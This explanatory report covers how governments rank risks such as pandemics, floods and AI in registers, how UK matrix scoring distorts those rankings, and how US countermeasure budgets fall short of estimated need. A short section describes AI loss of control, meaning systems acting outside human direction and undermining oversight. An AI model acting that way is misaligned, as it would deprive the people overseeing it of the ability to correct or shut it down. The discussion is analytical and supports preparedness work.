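# Preparedness spending and the ranking of catastrophic AI risks

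## Risk registers, preparedness spending and catastrophic AI risks

A risk register is a list of possible harmful events, usually with a score for how likely and how damaging each one is. Governments keep registers of floods, pandemics, power cuts and attacks. AI companies keep something similar for the dangers of their own models, and panels of researchers have also ranked AI risks. Preparedness spending is money spent before an event on the capacity to detect it, withstand it, respond and recover. The risks ranked worst do not automatically get the most money, because several decisions lie between listing a risk and funding preparations for it, and different people make them.

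The United Kingdom is a convenient example because it publishes both a risk register and an account of how it makes one. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment covers the most serious risks to the country. The public version is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers health in more detail, and England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, write registers for their own areas.

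An AI company's nearest equivalent to a government's risk register is its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. While a government scores events, such as a flood of a certain size within the next five years, a framework typically sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI gives the label "High capability" to a model that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and it can apply that label without estimating how likely an attack is in a given year.

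Expert panels produce a third kind of list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Participants could see each other's ratings and reasons, then revise their own. The results are averages of the specialists' beliefs, and the researchers warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Such panels also have no budget and no duty to plan for anything.

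All these lists are meant to help people set priorities. The UK puts its risks on common scales so that planners can compare a heatwave with a cyberattack and decide which to work on first. Saeri and colleagues explain that prioritising is necessary because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. They cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, which advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocate effort in proportion to the expected harm. Following that advice would tie spending fairly closely to ranking. But a register seldom does this by itself, because a square on a risk matrix (the grid that places each risk by its likelihood class and its impact class) doesn't include a budget or a list of what to buy.

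The word "catastrophic" means different things on different lists. In the UK register it is the top of a five-point impact scale, and a failure of the drinking-water supply has that score in the 2026 edition. For Saeri and colleagues it means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss. They concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm. A risk can therefore be rated catastrophic on two lists whose estimates of its severity differ considerably.

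### Acute and chronic risks

An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a flood or an attack, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that does harm over years. The UK Government assesses acute risks in the National Risk Register and 26 chronic risks in a separate *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025. The guide to the register gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

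Whether a risk is classed as acute or chronic matters for spending, because planners can ask what they would need on the first day of an acute event, and how much of it. A chronic problem has no such day, so it is harder to say what being ready for it would involve.

AI doesn't fit very well as either an acute or a chronic risk, because capable systems spread gradually but several of the disasters people fear from them would be discrete events. The UK Government partly allows for this overlap by requiring the owners of acute risks to show, at every update of the register, how chronic risks, including AI, interact with acute risks and make them worse.

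### Prevention and preparedness

Prevention means stopping a disaster from happening. *Prevention* (2017), from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines it as measures "to avoid existing and new disaster risks" and includes among its examples an embankment that keeps a river out of a town. Preparedness means being ready in case the town floods anyway. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) defines it as the knowledge and capacities to anticipate a disaster, respond to it and recover. A physical example is a stockpile of pumps and boats in a depot behind the embankment.

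Vaccination can count as prevention or preparedness, depending on when the vaccine is used. UNDRR counts routine immunisation as prevention because it stops the disease from spreading in the first place. A stock of vaccine kept for an outbreak that may never come is preparedness.

Spending on prevention and spending on preparedness should be recorded separately. A government that has built a good flood embankment may reasonably keep fewer pumps, but it would look negligent to someone who counted only pumps. With AI, the opposite mistake of counting only prevention seems more likely, because a company can spend heavily on making its model refuse dangerous requests while nobody pays to prepare for the refusals failing.

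### The catastrophic AI risks

Three risks recur in discussions of AI catastrophe.

- AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons: someone uses an AI system's instructions, troubleshooting or designs to make a pathogen, toxin or chemical agent that they could not have made, or not as easily, without it.
- AI-enabled cyberattack: attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or run an intrusion, and so strike faster or at more targets.
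- Loss of control: AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

Of the three risks, cyberattack has the most evidence, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of attacks and fraud as strong. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from this.

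The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests of AI models. In one study o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Making a weapon takes more than answering questions about a protocol, and some experts think that getting equipment, obtaining controlled materials and carrying out difficult procedures would still stop most novices. Direct experiments are rare because a realistic one could break the law or make a recipe public. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. These safeguards were a precaution, so they are little help to a budget official in judging the size of the danger.

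Loss of control is the most disputed catastrophic AI risk. Some experts consider extinction a plausible outcome, while others find the whole scenario implausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and so does not cover the systems of 2026.

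Officials who must pay for protection therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may occur before they have it.

The distinction between prevention and preparedness also applies to AI, at least for two of the three risks. Against a biological attack, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences (prevention), while governments can hold medical countermeasures such as vaccines and antibiotics (preparedness). Against a cyberattack, organisations can require a second proof of identity at login (prevention) and keep offline backups from which to rebuild (preparedness). Bengio and colleagues list such measures in a table that covers weapons, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation. The table has no row for loss of control, and the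 closest is a general row with entries such as incident response protocols and designs that keep a human in the loop. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI risks, and they take many of their examples from emergencies unrelated to AI.

### From a list to protection

Six steps lead from a list to protection: identify the risk, score it, set requirements, budget, buy, and keep the purchase usable.

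In the UK, officials consult experts inside and outside government on which risks to assess, and each risk has a lead government department that is responsible for it and must plan for it. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), that department estimates how likely the risk is over the next two to five years and how much harm it would do. Panels of technical and scientific experts then review the work. Each risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week event in a large urban area, with essential services such as electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks.

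Setting requirements means turning that scenario into quantities, such as how many people will need shelter and how many days a hospital must run without mains power. The UK calls these figures planning assumptions. Responders use them to know what to be ready for, and the government checks itself against them one response capability at a time. A response capability is a defined ability to deal with one consequence of an emergency, such as evacuation and shelter, together with its staff, equipment and plans. The 2026 check covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team had the job of challenging it. The assessment is internal, so outsiders have trouble learning which capabilities fell short.

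UNDRR counts budgetary capacity among the essentials of preparedness, since a duty to plan for a flood does not fund any pumps. The funding gap is the difference between what a stated requirement would cost and the money provided for it. The body that keeps the risk register does not always pay. The UK's guide, for example, asks the owners of critical sites to make sure that they have working backup generators, which leaves that purchase to the private sector. The question of who pays is harder with AI. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and most of the vulnerability to users and the public, so the parties best placed to pay for protection would not be the ones who suffer most without it.

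Buying equipment takes longer than approving the budget for it, because someone has to write a specification, find a supplier with spare capacity, and recruit and train the people who will use it. What has been built up then has to be maintained, because medicines expire, batteries go flat and trained staff leave, but maintenance is dull work and easy to cut. UNDRR uses a separate term, readiness, for the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when needed. Assessing readiness requires an exercise, since an inventory shows only what is in the depot.

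### Four kinds of failure

Suppose that a city floods and its residents go without help. There are four different ways in which the city could have arrived there.

*Not listed* means that nobody had put a flood in the register, so no department was responsible for it and no one worked out what it would require. A risk missing from one list may be on another, and the UK Government says it leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, so absence from a public list shows only that the risk is not on that list.

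A flood risk is *listed but not funded* if it was in the register, perhaps near the top, but the pumps got no budget or one far below the requirement. The label also covers risks for which nobody set a requirement, because a finance ministry then has nothing to fund.

Preparedness spending can fail because it was planned around the wrong scenario, even if every step after the risk scoring went well. For example, a city might buy good pumps and boats for a river flood, then be flooded by a cloudburst that overwhelms the drains in a district with no depot. In the UK, the reasonable worst case for a pandemic was based on influenza, as the Cabinet Office acknowledges, and protective supplies ran short when Covid-19 arrived.

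Equipment can be right for the disaster that occurs but unusable when it is needed. For example, flood pumps cannot be used if their fuel has gone bad or the only people who knew how to run them have retired.

The last two are easy to confuse because in both the money has been spent and the equipment does not help. They differ in whether the equipment would have worked in the event it was bought for. If so, the scenario was wrong; if not, the fault lies in the buying or upkeep.

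More money is the obvious remedy only when a risk is listed but not funded. If a program is built on the wrong scenario, more money buys more of the wrong preparations, and protection will look better in the accounts than it is.

Existing preparations can also partly cover a risk that is missing from the list, because the UK prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of an essential service. A hospital generator works as well after an AI-enabled attack on the grid as after a storm. This approach covers only part of the harm from a biological attack. Masks and hospital beds are useful against most respiratory infections, but some of the harm can only be addressed with a vaccine against the particular pathogen. The approach probably covers least in a loss of control, where responders would first need a way to find and shut down the AI systems involved, which stockpiles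 for floods or pandemics don't provide.

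## How governments score and rank national risks

The UK government places each risk on its register's matrix by scoring one scenario for likelihood and impact. The procedure is fairly simple but involves many choices, and a different choice can move a risk several squares even when the danger hasn't changed.

### Choosing the scenario

Pandemics range from mild to devastating, so before officials can estimate the probability of one, they have to choose a specific version, called the reasonable worst-case scenario. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), half the population falls ill with a respiratory disease, 4% of those people need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a country of about 67 million, that means 33.6 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and 840,000 dead. Officials made no allowance for people changing their behaviour or for government measures slowing the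 spread.

The same register has a separate entry for an outbreak of a new infectious disease. Its scenario has up to 2,000 cases in the UK and a fatality rate of up to 25%, which means at most 500 deaths. Officials assumed that the virus spreads poorly between people and that border measures, isolation and the tracing of up to 200,000 contacts contain it. They note that if containment fails, the result is a large epidemic or a pandemic.

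Deaths in the two scenarios differ by a factor of almost 1,700, partly because one assumes a successful response and the other assumes no response. Either assumption is defensible, but someone comparing the two scenarios' positions on the matrix can't see that the assumptions differ.

A reasonable worst case can also be milder than something that has already happened. In the UK government's 2023 foot-and-mouth scenario, officials might have to cull about 1.9 million animals, compared with more than 6 million culled in the 2001 outbreak. The government attributes the lower figure to better control policies and tighter rules on moving livestock. That may well be right, but it means planners are preparing for an outbreak in which those controls work.

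### Scoring likelihood

Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. Officials sort it into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so very rare and fairly common events fit on one chart.

Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from past events and models. Attacks have less usable history, so officials judge their likelihood from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They convert that judgment to a percentage with a yardstick that intelligence analysts use to assign numbers to phrases such as "highly unlikely".

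The yardstick and the bands don't match very well. An attack that analysts would call "unlikely" (25–35%) scores 5, and so does one they would call "almost certain" (95–100%). The UK government says the top band is this wide because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. At the low end, the bands are finer than the yardstick, because the register divides the range up to 5% into three bands and analysts call all of it a "remote chance".

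A bigger problem for comparison is that the assessment periods differ. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five because, as the UK Government explains, malicious threats can change much more quickly. Converting both to a yearly chance makes them easier to compare. If *p* is the chance over *n* years, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

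At the 5% boundary between the third and fourth bands, the yearly chance is 2.5% for an attack (*n* = 2) and 1.0% for an accident (*n* = 5). The attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

For example, suppose an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening every year. The attack is scored over two years, which gives it a 4.0% chance and a score of 3. The accident is scored over five years, which gives it a 9.6% chance and a score of 4. A reader of the matrix would think the accident was more likely, although the two are equally likely in any given year.

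There is also a bias in the opposite direction. In the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment*, officials conceded that their way of assessing intelligence tended to push malicious risks towards the high-likelihood side of the matrix, and that they usually had less confidence in those scores than in the scores for accidents and natural hazards. There is no particular reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. A two-year forecast makes sense for a threat that changes fast, but officials could keep it and still convert all likelihoods to yearly chances before plotting them.

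### Scoring impact

Officials score the harm from each scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The 2023 register gives the cut-offs for three of the measures, and the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) repeats them.

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
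|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The casualty classes overlap slightly in the original. The classes for deaths grow about fivefold at each step, while those for money grow tenfold. At the bottom of class 2, nine deaths count the same as £10 million, or roughly £1.1 million per death. At the bottom of class 5, about a thousand deaths count the same as £10 billion, or £10 million per death. A financial loss therefore has to be much larger per death to score as highly as the deaths in large disasters than in small ones, though probably nobody meant the table to set a monetary value on lives.

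Officials then combine the dimensions into a single impact score. An older edition of the UK government's register, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, used the mean of five dimensions. Under that rule, an imaginary disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would have scored 1 overall. Real disasters that kill thousands also cause disruption and fear, so the actual distortion was smaller, but averaging favours harm that is spread across several dimensions. The UK government now describes the score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that one very bad dimension counts for more than it used to.

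A risk's score can depend heavily on the analysis behind it. In the 2025 register, a failure of the water supply had an impact score of 1, the lowest available. In the 2026 edition, eighteen months later, it has a 5 and is in the same square of the risk matrix as the pandemic. The UK Government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected.

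The old score was probably badly wrong, since the country's water pipes are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in eighteen months. A finance ministry that followed the 2025 ranking would have put water near the bottom of its list. This doesn't show that the other scores are equally unreliable, since a move of four classes is unusual. Most of the score changes the UK government reported in 2025 were a single step, such as African swine fever going from 2 to 3 for impact.

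### Expert challenge

The department that scores a risk also has to plan for it, so it can be tempted to score the risk too high or too low. A high score can help the department argue for funding, but it also creates work, and embarrassment if its plans turn out to be inadequate. Outside reviewers are the main protection against both temptations.

Under an earlier version of the method, at least ten review groups examined the most cross-cutting risks, according to an official description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Their members came from government, business and universities, and their subjects included cyber security, economics, natural hazards and behavioural science. By 2026, each review group had an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office. Reviewers look for gaps in the evidence and for places where two departments have scored similar harm differently.

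Officials also rate their confidence in each score. In the register's individual entries, lines extending from the plotted dot show how far away the true position might be. The summary matrix, which most people will remember, omits these lines.

### Problems with the matrix

The top impact class has no upper limit, which is the most serious problem for ranking catastrophic risks. An event that kills 1,001 people scores 5 for deaths, and so does the pandemic scenario with its 840,000. If officials had kept adding classes, each five times the size of the last, class 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, the pandemic would be in class 9, and the death of everyone in the country would be in class 11.

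Similarly, the bottom likelihood band has no lower limit, so a one-in-600 chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. The matrix is therefore worst at distinguishing between events that are both very rare and very large, where many of the most extreme risks would have to be placed.

The grid can also put two risks in the wrong order. A risk with a 26% chance of killing 900 people scores 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while a risk with a 0.5% chance of killing 840,000 people scores 2 and 5. A planner who multiplied the scores would give the first risk 20 points and the second 10, but the expected deaths (the chance multiplied by the number killed) are 234 for the first and 4,200 for the second. The UK government's published method plots the two scores without multiplying them, though a busy reader of a coloured grid may well do something like the multiplication by eye.

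Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such errors are a general weakness of these grids. A grid can rate the smaller of two risks higher, or give the same rating to risks of very different size. Finer classes would reduce these errors, but any grid that sorts continuous quantities into boxes will lose some of the information needed to set a budget.

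To keep details secret, the UK government combines certain sensitive risks into groups and plots each group on its risk matrix as a single dot, at the average of its members' scores. If a group contained a devastating attack that scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and a trivial one that scored 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, the dot would appear at 3 for both, which describes neither attack. When officials lowered the combined likelihood of conventional attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3 in 2025, the public could not tell which attacks had become less likely.

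Splitting a danger into separate entries can make it look smaller. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2019 that a single scenario could mask cumulative risk. In its example, a particular foot-and-mouth scenario might be unlikely, while an outbreak of one of the many other exotic animal diseases was much more likely. As a hypothetical illustration, five unrelated diseases that each have a 3% chance of arriving would each score 3 for likelihood, but the chance that at least one arrives is 14%, which would score 4. A department buying laboratory capacity usable against all five should base its decision on the 14% figure.

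In 2019, the people who made the UK's matrix asked readers to focus more on the planning that followed from each risk than on its position on the grid. They also warned that position alone should not decide strategy. Part of the reason is that the UK plans for consequences that many risks share, and a scenario in a moderate position on the grid can still cause the worst version of one of those consequences.

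So the designers of the method intended some mismatch between a risk's ranking and its funding. A highly ranked risk may have a small budget because cheap measures are enough, or because equipment bought for another purpose already meets the need. Showing that a risk is neglected requires comparing its funding with what preparing for it requires.

### National methods outside the UK

The United States attempted a national ranking in 2011, called the Strategic National Risk Assessment. Health security researcher Crystal Watson writes in *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks* (2017) that the Department of Homeland Security collected data on the likelihood and consequences of natural hazards, accidents and attacks, and specialists then judged how the risks compared. The assessment was meant to inform a national preparedness goal that a presidential directive had called for.

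The department did not directly use the assessment to plan federal programs, and according to Watson, nobody had repeated or revised it by early 2017. American agencies continued to assess risks within their own fields. Homeland Security compared chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, the Department of Defense looked at threats to its personnel and bases, and state and local agencies examined the disasters most relevant to them. In Watson's account, the country lacked a single place to compare a pandemic with an earthquake or a terrorist attack.

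This is a different weakness from the UK's. Even excellent separate assessments can leave a president with no basis for moving money from one hazard to another. The UK's common scale has the distortions described above, but they are at least public, so people can dispute them.

Watson cited Britain and Canada as examples to follow because both had produced assessments covering natural, accidental and deliberate disasters. She noted that methods range from fully numerical to entirely based on expert judgement, and that the American, British and Canadian assessments all combined the two. She recommended that the White House start a regular national assessment because it has a view of the whole government. She warned that the results would be highly uncertain for rare events and should never be the only basis for a decision.

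Risk assessment also varies somewhat within the UK. The Cabinet Office reports that the Welsh Government keeps its own classified register, which adapts the national risks to conditions in Wales, and that the Scottish Government is developing an assessment specific to Scotland.

### Criticism and revision

In January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for an external review of its method. One lesson in the Academy's *Building resilience* was that scenarios are useful for exploring uncertainty. The UK had mostly used them more narrowly, to give planners one agreed version of each disaster to prepare for.

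The difference matters because two versions of a disaster can require different purchases. The 2023 register mentions variations on its pandemic scenario, including a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus and a new sexually transmitted infection. Masks would help against the coronavirus but not the sexually transmitted infection. If only one version receives a score, budget writers can easily forget the others.

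A House of Lords special inquiry into risk assessment and risk planning also informed the review, which the UK government called the most substantial since the assessment began. The results appeared in the 2023 register. Officials extended the assessment period for non-malicious risks to five years, added a measure of the government's ability to deliver services, and updated other measures, including the one for disruption to education. They also removed chronic risks, which now include AI, from the register, partly because estimates of probability and impact work less well for them.

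Officials also changed the pandemic entry. In a later classified assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, they replaced the single-disease scenario with a more generic one and raised the likelihood scores of both the pandemic and the smaller outbreak of a new disease. At about the same time, they lengthened the assessment period, which raises the chance of an event even if its yearly chance stays the same. The higher scores alone therefore do not show that officials thought pandemics had become more frequent.

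The UK used to update the whole assessment every two years. Since the 2025 edition, officials have revised individual risks as new evidence arrives. This should help with cases like the water supply, where the old score would otherwise have stood until the next full update. But risks in the same edition may now have been assessed at different times, which makes them a little harder to compare.

These changes do little to address the objection that the method discards extremes. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, argued in *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023) that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks, including threats to human survival. They also objected that governments seldom justify basic choices such as the time horizon and the scenario, even though these choices affect the ranking.

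A rough calculation shows why leaving out the extremes could matter. Suppose the UK's pandemic scenario has a 10% chance over five years, which is within its official band, and a far worse pandemic, with 30 million deaths, has a 0.1% chance (an invented number). The expected deaths are 84,000 for the official scenario and 30,000 for the extreme one. Officials would discard the extreme scenario as highly unlikely, which would leave out about a quarter of the combined expected deaths.

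There is a decent argument for discarding a scenario in which almost half the country dies. The UK government wants planning to be proportionate, and a local official can do little with an instruction to prepare for that many deaths. Hospitals and mortuaries of the necessary size would be prohibitively expensive, and there might not be enough healthy staff to run them.

That argument works better for preparedness than for prevention. Stopping a dangerous pathogen from leaving a laboratory costs the same whether it would have killed a thousand people or 30 million, and the possibility of the extreme outcome is a large part of the reason to pay for it. A register that omits the extremes can still help planners decide how many hospital beds they need, but it tends to understate the value of prevention. If the extremes don't belong in an emergency planner's register, another part of government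 needs to list them.

Officials are reviewing the method again. The Cabinet Office says they will consider using several scenarios for each risk, check that the analysis is robust, and add guidance on how emergencies affect vulnerable people. It plans to start applying the lessons in 2027, eight years after it first admitted in writing that a single scenario could hide other versions of the same risk.

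Assessing several scenarios per risk would address much of the Academy's concern, and planners could at least compare a severe pandemic with a moderate one. It would not fix the scale's open-ended top class. If officials added a second pandemic scenario with 30 million deaths and kept the present scale, its impact score would be 5, the same as the existing pandemic scenario's.

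## How a ranked risk becomes a budget and a purchase

UK officials set out the quantities to prepare for in the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, and departments put a price on them later, when they ask the Treasury for money. The United States has a separate system for medical countermeasures, and its officials publish much more about the costs.

### From a UK score to a request for money

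Officials need extra assumptions to work out how much to buy for a given scenario. In the 2023 register's pandemic scenario, 1.34 million people need hospital care. If each patient stays for eight days and staff use ten masks per patient per day (both invented figures), hospitals need about 107 million masks. If patients stay for sixteen days, hospitals need twice as many, but the risk's score is the same. Officials can therefore score a risk well and still plan for the wrong number of masks because they misjudged how long patients stay.

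The Cabinet Office writes that the government is now acting on the "systemic findings" of its 2026 check on response capabilities, the National Capabilities Assessment, but it doesn't say what those findings are. Officials have also been assessing Local Resilience Forums since September 2024, on subjects including fuel shortages, floods, cyber incidents and excess deaths. That work has helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. Such a gap could leave equipment in a national depot with no local plan for collecting it.

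Once a weakness is found, the lead government department has to pay for correcting it from its existing budget or bid for more money in a spending review, the process in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. Giving each risk to one department makes it clear who is accountable and leaves planning to people who already handle the subject. But the bid competes with the department's everyday services, whose users complain about cuts. The harm may also fall on somebody else's budget, as when a power cut fills the hospitals. A risk can easily go unfunded at this point, even if everyone involved accepts its score.

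The Cabinet Office's 2026 implementation report gives no rule for turning a risk's score into a sum of money. The Treasury may use one internally, but outsiders can't test a budget against it. Most of the sums the Cabinet Office reports are for programmes that serve many risks, such as £3.5 million in 2026/27 to strengthen Local Resilience Forums in five areas. Nobody could sensibly divide that among the register's 95 entries. The public can see a risk's score but not the cost of preparing for it, so they can't work out the funding gap.

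### From an American threat to a requirement

American law requires the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to publish a five-year budget plan for medical countermeasures and update it every year. The latest edition, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), came out in July. The 2025 edition, legally due sixteen months earlier, never appeared.

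The Secretary of Homeland Security first decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents are a material threat to national security. HHS then assesses how exposure would affect the population and which products would help. The secretary's decision on each agent is yes or no, and ASPR can spend one of its main funds, Project BioShield, only on agents with a formal threat determination. ASPR has other money for research and for pandemic influenza.

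Next, officials set quantities for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of drugs, vaccines and supplies. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the procedure. Experts from several agencies recommended an amount of each product, based on threat assessments and on scenarios that specified, for instance, how many people would need treatment. They also ranked the products by how critical each one was, how many threats it covered, how well it worked, and how easy it was to maintain and use. Because they were ranking products, a good drug against a moderate threat could rank above a poor drug against a severe one.

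Stockpile officials turned the recommendations into a spending plan that fitted the budget they expected. Senior officials made the trade-offs, the plan became a budget request, and the stockpile's staff revised it once Congress had appropriated the money. All this took about three years. A review of what the stockpile held in March 2016 was ready in May 2017 and guided purchases for fiscal year 2019. (The American fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, and the American budget years below are all fiscal years.)

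There were no reviews from 2017 to 2019. ASPR was reorganising the expert group, and officials told GAO that nobody had been responsible for getting the reviews done. For 2020 to 2022, the stockpile's staff relied on the 2016 review and on instructions from the head of ASPR. When the reviews resumed, ASPR wrote them largely on its own, and officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described their chance to comment as a formality. A purchase in 2022 could therefore rest on a six-year-old judgement about which products mattered, and so prepare for the wrong scenario.

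### One anthrax vaccine

CYFENDUS is a vaccine for people who have been exposed to anthrax. Homeland Security has issued a threat determination for anthrax, so CYFENDUS could receive BioShield money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run early trials of the vaccine. ASPR's development arm, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), supported the later work and the first purchases. The law allows such purchases before a product is approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the vaccine in 2023 for people aged 18 to 65, to be taken with antibiotics. Using it in children would require further permission.

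After approval, the cost is supposed to move from BARDA to the stockpile's own annual appropriation. ASPR records $50 million of BioShield money for anthrax vaccines in 2025 and none after that. It schedules CYFENDUS, one of those vaccines, to transfer in 2026 and gives the stockpile $30 million a year for the vaccine from 2025 to 2029, or $150 million in all.

That $150 million is not an estimate of what the requirement would cost. ASPR's earlier editions estimated the full cost for CYFENDUS and some other products, but the 2026 edition "scales back" the figures for CYFENDUS, a smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments. ASPR explains that the old estimates did not match past appropriations or what manufacturers could produce. Limited production is a good reason to plan a smaller purchase, but a history of small appropriations is not, because it has no bearing on how many people would need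 the vaccine after an attack. If officials lower the requirement to fit the budget, the funding gap shrinks even though they have bought no more doses.

It is hard to tell how far the purchases fall short in doses because GAO's public report omits some details of the stockpile's contents that HHS considers sensitive. GAO did report that in 2021 the stockpile held most of the recommended types of product but often not the recommended quantities, and that HHS officials blamed their budget for the shortfall.

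### Estimated need and actual appropriations

In March 2024, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* estimated that $79.5 billion would be needed for 2023 to 2027. It projected a shortfall of $46.4 billion if funding stayed at the 2023 level. The previous estimate, in ASPR's *2022-2026 PHEMCE Budget*, was $64.0 billion.

The 2024 figures differ from those on ASPR's web page for the same budget, the *2023-2027 PHEMCE Multiyear Budget*, which gives a need of $71.1 billion instead of $79.5 billion, and a gap of $37.9 billion. Nearly all the difference comes from NIH, whose extra need above the 2023 level is $8.5 billion in the document and $442 million on the web page. ASPR doesn't explain the change on the page. Officials now seem to use the lower total, since the 2026 edition describes its figure as $4 billion below the previous one, which fits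 $71.1 billion but not $79.5 billion.

In that 2026 edition, ASPR estimates a need of $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029. Congress appropriated $6.7 billion for 2025, and the president requested about the same for 2026. If funding stays at the requested level, the gap will be $33.5 billion.

The $33.5 billion may be too low. NIH's figure for 2026 includes $1.7 billion for pandemic preparedness. ASPR's tables list that money as part of the president's request, but its appendix on methods describes it as officials' own judgement of what is needed. If the appendix is right, the request is about $5 billion and the gap is closer to $40 billion.

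ASPR's five-year totals also combine the money appropriated or requested for 2025 and 2026 with estimates of need for the last three years. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the agencies want $53.5 billion for those three years and would get $20 billion at flat funding. In the 2024 edition, 2025 was the first year with an estimate of need. Two years later ASPR had replaced that estimate with the actual appropriation, so the official gap no longer includes the shortfall for 2025.

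Comparing the two editions brings it back:

| Fiscal year 2025 | Need estimated in 2024 ($m) | Funding reported in 2026 ($m) | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 11,228 | 2,148 | 19% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 2,389 | 980 | 41% |
| NIH | 5,707 | 2,852 | 50% |
| FDA | 517 | 261 | 50% |
| CDC | 678 | 440 | 65% |
| Total | 20,520 | 6,681 | 33% |

Congress provided about a third of the estimated need. If NIH's need stays at its 2023 spending, as the web page roughly implies, the share rises to 38%. Neither figure includes emergency appropriations, which can be large (the stockpile received an extra $3.25 billion in 2021). But such money tends to arrive after an emergency has begun, when other countries are trying to buy the same things.

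"Need" here means what the agencies' own officials think they should spend if nothing else competed for the money, and agencies have an interest in a high estimate. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the 2026 budget lacks a cohesive plan, and that divided responsibility stops the government from setting clear priorities. So if Congress offers an extra $5 billion instead of $33.5 billion, nobody can work out from the total alone what to buy first.

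ASPR concedes that its stockpile figures don't cover the full cost of expanding the inventory to meet requirements, and its estimates also leave out what states and cities would spend to get products to patients. The $66.9 billion is probably best read as a wish list with estimated costs. It could well be too high for some items and too low for others, but errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

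### Where the gap opens

Much of the gap arises before Congress acts, when the White House decides how much to request. GAO found that in most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration had requested.

For example, Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2025 Appropriations Request* (2024) gives the official estimate of need for BARDA's 2025 research and development as $8.85 billion and the president's request as $970 million. The Alliance is an industry group whose members presumably stood to gain from a bigger budget, but even it asked for only $1.4 billion and did not treat the official estimate as a realistic request.

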